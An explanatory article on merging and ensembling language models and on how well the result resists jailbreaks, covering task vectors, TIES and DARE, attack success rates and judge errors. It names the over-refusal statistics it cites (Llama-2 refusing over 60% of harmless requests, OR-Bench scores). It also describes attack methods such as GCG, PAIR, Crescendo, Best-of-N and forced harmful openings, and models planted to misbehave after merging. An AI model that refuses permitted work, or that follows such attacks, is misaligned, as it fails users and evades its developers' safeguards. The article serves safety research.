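# Model merging and language-model ensembles: combining alignment across models and resisting adversarial prompts

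## What does it mean to combine the alignment of several models?

Model merging and output-level ensembling are two ways to build one system out of several language models. Merging combines the models' weights into a single new model. An output-level ensemble leaves the models unchanged, runs them on the same prompt and combines their outputs. Developers use both methods mostly to improve accuracy or add skills, but combining models may also affect safety. The original models have usually been trained in how to behave, including which requests to refuse, and combining them may weaken, preserve or occasionally strengthen that behaviour.

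### Weights, fine-tuning and alignment

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Most research on the safety of combined models uses openly available models with about 7 to 14 billion weights, which is small next to the largest open models. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Unless it comes from a filter that a company has placed around the model, a refusal is a sequence of tokens that the weights have made likely.

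Training sets a model's weights in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report calls the result a "base model". Writers on merging mostly use "base model" to mean the shared starting point of the models they want to merge, which has usually had safety training already, and they call the product of pre-training alone the "pretrained model".

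Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Alignment training is fine-tuning aimed at behaviour. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, and an earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, lists conversational tone and formatting among the Spec's subjects, alongside the reasons for refusing. The research on merging is narrower. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of merged models almost always assess safety by giving the model fixed harmful prompts and checking whether it complies. A finding that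 a merge "preserves alignment" therefore usually means that the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

### One example, two routes

Suppose a developer makes two copies of an aligned open-weight model, gives one further safety training, and fine-tunes the other on mathematics. The developer wants a system that solves mathematics problems as well as the mathematics copy and refuses harmful requests as reliably as the safety-trained one.

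The mathematics copy may not be good enough by itself, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, on ordinary data sets and then gave it 330 harmful instructions. It answered 1.5% of them harmfully before fine-tuning, compared with 3.3% after training on mathematics problems, 15.4% after training on database queries and 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% after the same fine-tuning. The loss therefore depends a good deal on the model and the data, and for mathematics it was small in both models.

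To merge the two copies, the developer adds together their changes to each weight, which produces a third model. The developer can then delete the two copies. To build an ensemble, the developer keeps both copies running and combines their probabilities for each next token.

The arithmetic of merging rests on the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the list of differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

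τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model. Ilharco and colleagues started from the pretrained model, but work on safety more often starts from an aligned one. When the base is a pretrained model, alignment is one of the changes that the merge adds, whereas an aligned base already has most of the alignment, and the question is how much the added task vectors disturb it.

The general merge formula, in the form that Ma and colleagues give, is:

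θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ f(τᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a merging coefficient, which sets the weight of one task vector, and f is the processing the method applies to the vector first. Plain task arithmetic applies none. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, discard part of each vector to reduce conflicts. With a single unprocessed task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. If the coefficients of several unprocessed vectors add up to 1, the base cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

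If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the safety-trained copy and 0.47 in the mathematics copy, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.04 and −0.03. Adding both to the base at full strength gives 0.51, which removes most of the change safety training made to this weight. Whether that matters depends on what the weight contributes, which nobody can tell from its value.

A task vector can carry behaviour as well as skill. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8% and hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Toxicity in a model of that generation is much simpler than refusal in a modern assistant, but the experiment shows why people thought alignment might be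 added by arithmetic.

The simplest ensemble has a formula of its own. For the text so far, x, and each candidate next token, y, it averages the members' probabilities:

P(y | x) = (1/n) Σ Pᵢ(y | x)

The members can also have unequal shares, as long as the shares add up to 1. Other ensembles compare or vote on whole answers, or choose one model before generating any text.

The two formulas look alike but give different results. Suppose that, on some harmful request, the safety-trained copy assigns 98% probability to tokens that open a refusal and the mathematics copy assigns 60%. The ensemble averages these to 79%, and its probability always falls between those of its members. A merged model may refuse more or less often than either copy, because the effects of its combined weights do not simply add up across many layers of computation, so the developer has to test it to find out.

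### What each route needs and costs

Merging requires access to the weights, which rules out models available only through an online service. It also requires models with identical architectures, because each weight must have a counterpart in the other model. In practice, the models should also start from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately may therefore do the same job with their units in different places, and averaging them would mix unrelated parts. Copies of one base model avoid this problem because their units stay where the base had them.

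Copies of one base also stay close together, and closeness limits the damage. If loss is the measure of error that training drives down, then the plain average of two models, θ_avg, satisfies:

loss(θ_avg) ≤ ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] + (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The constant L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Song and Zheng use the bound to show why a shared starting point helps. For the developer in the example, the guarantee is modest because it compares the merged model's loss with the average loss of the two copies, while the developer wanted to match the better copy in each respect.

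A merged model takes as much compute to run as one of the models it was made from. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a small text-classifying model rather than a chatbot, reports that merging took seconds on an ordinary processor and needed no training data. Fine-tuning jointly on all the tasks took about twice the compute of a plain training run and would have to be redone for every new specialist model. Testing the merges took longer than making them, at about a minute for each of the 156 merged models. The study concludes that a merge without a good set of tests is "a blind guess". This is a concern for safety because refusal under attack is much harder to test than accuracy.

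Ensembling places fewer restrictions on the models than merging does. They can have different architectures and no common ancestor. Averaging requires their token probabilities, but methods that work on finished answers need only the text. Unrelated models also tend to split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be averaged directly. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the remedies, the most direct of which is to combine all the vocabularies into one and average over that. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) instead lets each model keep its own tokens and constrains the search for the next token so that the models agree on the text their tokens spell out.

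Averaging the predictions of n models requires n network runs for every token. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026), Fu, Jiang and colleagues found that spreading the models over several machines helps little, because the machines must exchange results after each token. They instead pick one model at random for each token, with probability equal to its weight in the average, and draw the token from that model alone. This gives each token exactly the same probability as averaging does, and generation ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster. The operator still has to keep every model available.

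The extra computation of ensembling can improve results on ordinary tasks. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia et al., 2026) compared the methods on 256 tasks, using ten specialists that came from one model of 2.8 billion weights. Ensembling gave a lower error than merging but needed ten runs per token instead of one. Routing, which mixes the specialists' weights separately for each input, did better still. The study did not test refusal, where the order may be different.

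### Jailbreaks and three different threats

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make an aligned model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some hide the request in a story or a role, some translate or encode it, and some come from an automated search that keeps changing the prompt until the model complies. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, compliant answer.

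Developers have made very uneven progress against jailbreaks. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried a large set of publicly known techniques on four flagship models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They found no jailbreak that worked broadly against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but dozens that did against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These four are complete commercial products, whereas the open models in merging research usually face attacks without a company's filters around them.

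A hostile user who writes jailbreaks is only one of the dangers to a combined system, and papers on the subject do not always specify which danger they address. In the hostile-user case, the developer is honest, the models contain nothing hidden, and the attacker controls only the prompt. Ma and colleagues assume this case, in which someone attacks a merged model whose developer wanted to add a skill and did not intend to reduce safety.

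A flawed or malicious model in the combination is a different problem, because it can cause harm even when the user is innocent. Developers often take the models they combine from public collections. One of these may be a refusal-removed model, which somebody has edited or fine-tuned so that it no longer refuses requests, or it may contain changes that an attacker planted to take effect after merging. Defenders need to inspect the models or combine them so that one bad model cannot decide the outcome.

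Safety can also disappear without an adversary, as in the rise in harmful answers that Qi and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning. Adding task vectors can have a similar effect when the weight changes that produce a skill interfere with those that produce refusal.

The dangers can occur together, as when a hostile user exploits an accidental loss of alignment. But evidence that a system withstands one danger is weak evidence that it withstands another. An ensemble may reliably outvote a single corrupted member and still fail on a prompt that works on all its members. Similarly, a merged model may show no accidental loss of alignment on plain harmful requests but still fail against a competent jailbreak.

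### Refusal in the first few tokens

That last possibility arises partly from how alignment training usually produces refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that aligned models and their pretrained versions assign to each token of harmful answers. These probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases.

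The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, and it has few opportunities to lower the second. People who write example answers do not normally start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and a model that already opens with a refusal seldom produces the harmful beginnings that training could penalize.

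Two experiments show how strongly the opening of an answer affects whether the rest is harmful. When Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no alignment training, to begin its answers with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. When they forced the aligned version to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens in 57.0%. Further fine-tuning on examples that start harmfully and then turn to refusal cut these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%, so the weakness is not inherent to language models.

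These are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has persisted. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) again found, in three models, that a standard training method was weak beyond the opening of the answer. Its staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. The network's internal state still seems to contain the information needed for a late refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, and reports that the internal state at that point indicated harmful content more clearly the longer the answer had run.

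Both routes share this weakness. A merge that shifts only the probabilities of a few opening tokens could remove much of a model's tendency to refuse without affecting its mathematical ability. In an ensemble that averages probabilities, all members continue from the same text. In the invented example above, the two copies give a refusing start a combined probability of 79%, leaving 21% for other openings. Whenever the system draws an opening that begins to comply, the safety-trained copy must continue from text it would almost never have produced itself. Qi and colleagues found aligned models weakest in this situation.

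## How is resistance to adversarial prompts measured?

Tests of resistance to jailbreaks follow the same procedure for a single model, a merge or an ensemble. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, rewrite each one with an attack or leave it unchanged, collect the model's answers, and have a judge, usually another language model, label them. From the labels they calculate the attack success rate (ASR). The details vary, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work. Some of these differences can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

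### The requests and what counts as success

Researchers commonly use three lists of requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful instructions, some of them near-duplicates. HarmBench has 400 text requests and another 110 that come with images. Of the text requests, 200 are ordinary harmful instructions, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 100 refer to a supporting passage. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics.

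Some lists contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 supposedly prohibited requests that Chu and colleagues published, and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything unsafe.

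Definitions of a successful attack differ too. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if it is a clear attempt to do what the request asked, even if it contains, for example, code that doesn't work. This separates the model's compliance from its competence. StrongREJECT, another scoring method, gives refusals zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

When a test allows several attempts at each request, the request usually counts as a success if any attempt works:

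ASR = (requests with at least one harmful answer) / (all requests)

The rate is therefore a share of requests, not of attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, so allowing more attempts per request can raise it.

### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A static test gives the model a fixed set of prompts once. These may be plain requests or requests placed inside a template, which is fixed text that sets up something like a role or a story. Static tests take few resources and are easy to repeat, but they don't account for a real attacker's ability to see what failed and try something else.

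An adaptive attack changes its prompts in response to the target. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) does this by gradient search. It needs the model's weights to work out how changes to a string of tokens added to the prompt would affect the probability that the answer opens with agreement. This targets the answer's opening tokens, which mostly determine whether the model refuses. GCG is slow, taking Mazeika and colleagues 20 minutes per request on a 7-billion-parameter model.

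PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only the text of the target model's replies. A second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. Chao and colleagues report an average of 34 queries per request for PAIR and 256,000 for GCG against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with weak alignment. Crescendo, another adaptive attack, spreads the request over a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates turn by turn.

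Researchers can also develop prompts on one model and replay them on another. These transferred attacks are useful when the target's weights are secret, but they tend to overstate the target's resistance. Chao and colleagues found that GCG prompts succeeded on 80% of requests against undefended Vicuna, but on 4% when replayed against Vicuna with SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. GCG had optimised those prompts against the undefended model, so an attack aimed at the defence might do much better. Similarly, a merged model that resists prompts developed on one of its parents might be more vulnerable to prompts developed on the merged model itself.

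### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

A low success rate shows only that the tested attacks failed; other attacks may still succeed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chao and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for PAIR and a popular template, and 3% for GCG. A fourth attack, which combined a hand-tuned prompt with random search, succeeded on 90% of the same requests. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack. They also found no correlation between robustness and size within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring for research on small merged models, although the models tested date from early 2024 or before.

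The rate also depends on how many rounds and settings the attacker can try. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three different sets of instructions for the attacking model. The best set succeeded on 24% of requests after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. An attacker who tried all three sets for three rounds would have succeeded on 88%, because each set worked on some requests where the others failed. An attack that teaches the target model a cipher succeeded on 17% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B with the best of 36 settings, and on 43% with all 36 combined.

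Simply asking again helps as well, because models usually draw their tokens at random. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Allowing more attempts per request raises the measured success rate. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with no attack and an ordinary level of randomness in the model's outputs. With one attempt per request, the success rate was 0%. With 100, a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

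The formula applies to one request at a time, so p can't be an average rate across requests. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests on the first try. If the same fifth of the requests always succeeds and the others never do, fifty tries still give 20%. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, practically all of them will succeed at least once in fifty tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in two Llama 2 models. Making sampling more random left the single-try rate near 20% at all but the highest settings, but it gave more requests a small chance of success, so the rate over 49 tries rose.

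Some published comparisons are distorted because the attacks had different numbers of tries. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that only varies a model's sampling settings, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first rate was measured with 392 answers per request and the second with one. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing how many attempts each could make and how it arranged them.

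HarmBench and JailbreakBench make the model always choose its most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. These tests therefore miss answers that a user might get by retrying a prompt when the model samples its tokens. The approach also doesn't suit ensembles that pick a member at random for each token, as Fu and colleagues' method does.

### Errors by the judge

The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 answers from one of the three target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

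Trained judges are better, but estimates of their accuracy vary widely. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, agreed with human labels on 78.3% of answers in Chao and colleagues' comparison of six judges, and on 88.3% in Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain harmful requests, its accuracy ranged from 45% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

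These results differ partly because the judges were tested on different kinds of answers. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only those another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. They rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful. Mu also used a second set of answers, which contained no refusals. On that set, JailbreakBench's judging method, run on a different underlying model, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Judges seem to handle plain refusals well but struggle with the evasive, half-compliant or garbled answers that attacks often produce.

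Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still be counted as giving one on about 64% of requests after 50 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

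A judge can also favour one model over another. If it catches a share TPR of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless ones, the expected result is:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models both give harmful answers to half the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use an example with these totals to argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each model. Separate reporting matters for merged models because merging may change how a model writes as well as what it refuses.

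Ma and colleagues checked the judges in their study of merged models against 100 answers that they had labelled by hand, 41 of them harmful. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the human agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own label counts but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that flagged too many answers.

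For their main results, Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if both judges flag the answer. This rule matched the human labels on 84% of answers, compared with about 53% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.66. Adding the second judge made the labels less accurate than the HarmBench classifier's alone, but it also makes the reported success rates more conservative. All three kappas are rough estimates because they are based on only 100 answers.

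### Sampling error

Ma and colleagues report that an attack succeeded on 14 of 50 requests (28%) against one merge and on 36% against another with a larger merging coefficient. Those 50 requests stand in for all the harmful requests that people might make, and a different 50 would probably give a different count. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion, gives 95% intervals of about 17% to 42% for the first merge and 24% to 50% for the second. These figures don't show which merge is more robust.

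With 400 requests, the interval around 28% would shrink to about 24% to 33%. Reliably telling 28% from 36% would take more than 500 requests per model if each model got its own sample. Testing both models on the same requests and comparing the results request by request usually takes fewer, because some requests are harder than others for both models. But adaptive attacks take a lot of compute, and researchers often run them on only 50 or 100 requests. Many published rankings of merges by robustness are therefore based on differences too small to detect reliably with so few requests.

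The interval also doesn't account for chance variation between runs of the same attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) repeated an attack on the same undefended model and compared which requests succeeded each time. The correlation between two runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean exactly the same requests succeeded.

### Controls for a combined model

To measure how combining models affects their resistance, researchers need to run the same attack, with the same budget, on the parent models too. Otherwise, a weakness inherited from a parent will look like one caused by merging. Ma and colleagues found that the weakness often came from the base model. An adaptive attack should restart its search for each model.

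A merged model that produces gibberish or refuses everything will have a low attack success rate, so capability scores are also necessary. Researchers can catch the first problem with ordinary tests of mathematics or knowledge, and the second by measuring over-refusal on harmless prompts. On JailbreakBench's harmless requests, some of which are borderline, Chao and colleagues found that Vicuna refused 9% and Llama-2 more than 60%. Llama-2 also resisted three of their four attacks, but its high refusal rate makes that resistance look less impressive.

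Every model should be given the same system prompt, which is the standing instruction placed before the user's text, and the same decoding settings, which govern how the software chooses tokens and how long an answer can run. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when phrase matching was used to judge success. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench's default is 150. The judge should also be independent of the system under test. If an ensemble filters its own answers with Llama Guard, Llama Guard will be a poor judge of the answers that pass the filter.

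Finally, a test has to attack the whole system. Testing an ensemble's members one at a time shows whether each can fail, but not whether a single prompt can defeat them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model and used separate measurements of each to predict how the full stack would behave. They predicted that it would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. The separate measurements also underestimated how often attacks got through in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

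## What does merging aligned models achieve?

Merging lets a developer train separate models for different aims and then combine them without further training. In a detailed 2025 comparison, the best merging methods beat training one model on all the data, while the most popular ones did worse. Safety often improves less than the summary scores suggest, and some merged models lose much of the safety that one of the original models had.

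### The four standard methods

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the models' parameters, which dilutes any change found in only one model. An equal average of ten models keeps a tenth of such a change.

Task arithmetic adds the unprocessed task vectors to the base, usually scaling them all by the same coefficient λ. Developers normally try several values of λ and keep the one that tests best. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.4 as the usual recommendation when there is no data for such tests. Changes that several models share add up, so the merge can move a weight further from its base value than any single model did.

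Removing a behavior by subtracting a task vector has turned out to be harder than early results suggested. Ilharco and colleagues removed most of GPT-2's toxicity this way, but *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that the method did not work well on Llama-2-7B. The toxicity vector also contained changes that unrelated fine-tuning produces, and subtracting those damaged the model's general abilities. Subtraction worked better after the researchers removed whatever the vector shared with the task vectors of seven other models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels. A task vector from safety training may also contain changes unrelated to safety.

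TIES tries to stop the models' changes from drowning each other out. It has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (by default the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models. The sign of the total, plus or minus, is the elected sign.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base.

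Trimming is possible because most of the changes from fine-tuning hardly affect performance. Yadav and colleagues found that eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them. Even after trimming, the changes to some weights had opposite signs across just two models, and these conflicts became more common as models were added.

TIES reduces the performance lost in merging but doesn't eliminate it. With T5-Large, an older language model, separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. The TIES merge scored 76.9, task arithmetic 73.3 and plain averaging 59.6. One model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1.

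DARE (drop and rescale), which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thins out task vectors at random. It sets each change δ to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. The expected change stays the same:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs, so the errors from dropping some changes and enlarging others tend to cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and in some models 99%, with little loss of performance. Dropping even 30% or 40% without enlarging the rest noticeably hurt performance.

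DARE's errors cancel well enough only when the weight changes are small. It adds a variance of δ²p/(1 − p) to each weight, so the typical error grows in proportion to the change δ. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, but further pre-training quickly raises this to about 0.03, and DARE then fails. They tested instruction-following, mathematics and coding, so their results don't show whether DARE preserves refusal as well as it preserves those skills.

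DARE only prepares the task vectors. Developers then combine them by averaging, task arithmetic or TIES. Using DARE with TIES is called DARE-TIES.

### One weight, worked by hand

Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.4 and mathematics training lowered it by 0.1. Real changes are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. An equal average gives (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = +0.15, which is less than half of the safety change. Task arithmetic gives +0.3 with λ = 1 and +0.12 with λ = 0.4.

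For TIES, suppose both changes survive trimming. They add up to +0.3, so the elected sign is positive. TIES discards the −0.1 and averages over the safety change alone, so the merged model gets the full +0.4 if λ is 1.

When DARE with p = 0.9 is followed by averaging, the result depends on the random draw. In 81% of draws, DARE drops both changes and the weight stays as it was in the base. In 9%, it keeps only the safety change, enlarged to +4.0, and the averaged change is +2.0. In another 9%, it keeps only the mathematics change, and the averaged change is −0.5. In the remaining 1%, it keeps both, giving +1.5. The mean over all draws is +0.15, the same as for plain averaging.

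TIES favours safety here only because the safety change is bigger. If mathematics training had lowered the weight by 0.6, TIES would have kept the −0.6 and discarded the safety change. Trimming would also remove the safety change if it fell outside the top 20% of its own task vector. None of the four methods checks whether refusal depends on a weight, although some later ones, such as *SafeMERGE*, use a measure of safety to decide what to merge. Without such a check, the standard methods can pass on the faults of an unsafe model, as Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*.

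### Why averaging works at all

A common base keeps the models' units matched and their weights close together. Whether their average then works depends on the loss between them. Picture a straight line from one set of weights to the other, with α as the position along it:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

The loss barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on this line exceeds the loss of the worse endpoint:

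barrier = max over α of loss(θ(α)) − max(loss(θ₁), loss(θ₂))

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and every weighted average of them performs at least about as well as the worse of the two. According to Song and Zheng, copies of one base model usually have this property because they stay in the same basin, a connected region of weights where loss is low. Networks trained separately from random starting points are often connected too, but only by curved low-loss paths. Their average lies on the straight line between them, in a region of high loss.

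This explanation is incomplete for safety because loss is always measured on particular data. Along the line between two models, loss can stay level on mathematics problems but rise sharply on refusals. Song and Zheng also cite evidence that two models with a low-loss straight line between them rely on similar internal mechanisms. Averaging two models that both refuse reliably but learned to do so in different ways may therefore work badly, though that evidence does not concern refusal.

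### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in one model

The idea of merging models to serve several alignment aims goes back to 2023, when *Rewarded soups* proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model for each reward (a score for some desired quality) and then averaging the copies. The goal was a set of Pareto-optimal models, meaning models that can't be improved on one reward without getting worse on another. Personalized soups, from the same year, applied post-training merging to the preferences of individual users. Both methods are attractive because a developer trains the specialist models only once and can then change the balance between aims by changing each model's share in the merge.

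Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with training a single model on mixed data. They started from two models that already had alignment training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and used ten data sets of preferred and rejected answers. They sorted the data into five groups (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, and two combinations), trained one model on each group and merged the five. They also trained single models on three mixtures of the data. The best mixture used Hummer, a method that measures how much data sets conflict and limits the conflict.

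The alignment aims conflicted. Training Mistral on harmlessness data alone lowered its honesty score, the share of answers free of invented facts, from 62.2% to 59.0%. Training it on honesty data made it refuse many more harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues summarise each model by the average of its percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
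|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Linear averaging | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| DARE | +6.2% | +0.6% |
| TSVM | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

All four standard methods did worse than the best data mixture on both models. TSVM and RESM, Yang and colleagues' own method, did better. Both split the matrix of a layer's changes into directions ranked by strength, keep the strongest, and adjust them so that directions from different models overlap less. RESM also sets how many directions to keep in each layer and varies the models' shares from layer to layer.

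On Llama-3, RESM's 35% gain in harmlessness came entirely from less over-refusal, and it accounts for more than three quarters of RESM's gain in the summary score. The harmlessness score averages two tests. Salad-Bench gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model rates as safe, and OR-Bench measures over-refusal, with higher scores for models that refuse fewer harmless prompts. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while its Salad-Bench score fell slightly from 91.2 to 89.9. Less over-refusal is useful, but most people would not take it to mean a safer model. Plain averaging had a lower summary score but improved both tests, raising Salad-Bench from 91.2 to 91.7 and OR-Bench from 27.0 to 41.5.

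The evidence for merging is better on Mistral. RESM raised the Salad-Bench score from 78.1 to 84.3 and the OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 80.3. The specialist trained only on harmlessness data reached 85.4 on Salad-Bench but fell to 69.5 on OR-Bench. So the merge kept most of the specialist's gain in safety without its extra refusals, though honesty dropped slightly. TSVM did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' own method.

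Some of the small differences between methods mean little. Most of RESM's lead over TSVM on Llama-3 comes from the honesty test, where RESM gave ten more acceptable answers out of 500. How much merging appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3 on three of the data groups in turn, without merging, it gained 12.2%, more than with Hummer's mixture and close to the gain with TSVM. The same procedure improved Mistral by only 0.4%.

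Yang and colleagues also had favourable conditions for merging, since they trained all the specialists themselves, by one method and from one starting point. Developers who merge public models have less control. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) tested six merging methods on four open-weight models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Methods designed to reduce interference, including those that work with directions as TSVM does, typically did not notably improve on the base model.

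Even two kinds of safety training can conflict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged one copy of Gemma-3-1B trained to classify how harmful a request is with another trained to refuse adversarial requests. They report that the refusal training overwrote the ability to classify harm. The model has only 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may be able to retain both.

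### Merging an aligned model with its pretrained version

Merging can also undo part of alignment training on purpose. One reason to want this is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts n answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

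ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

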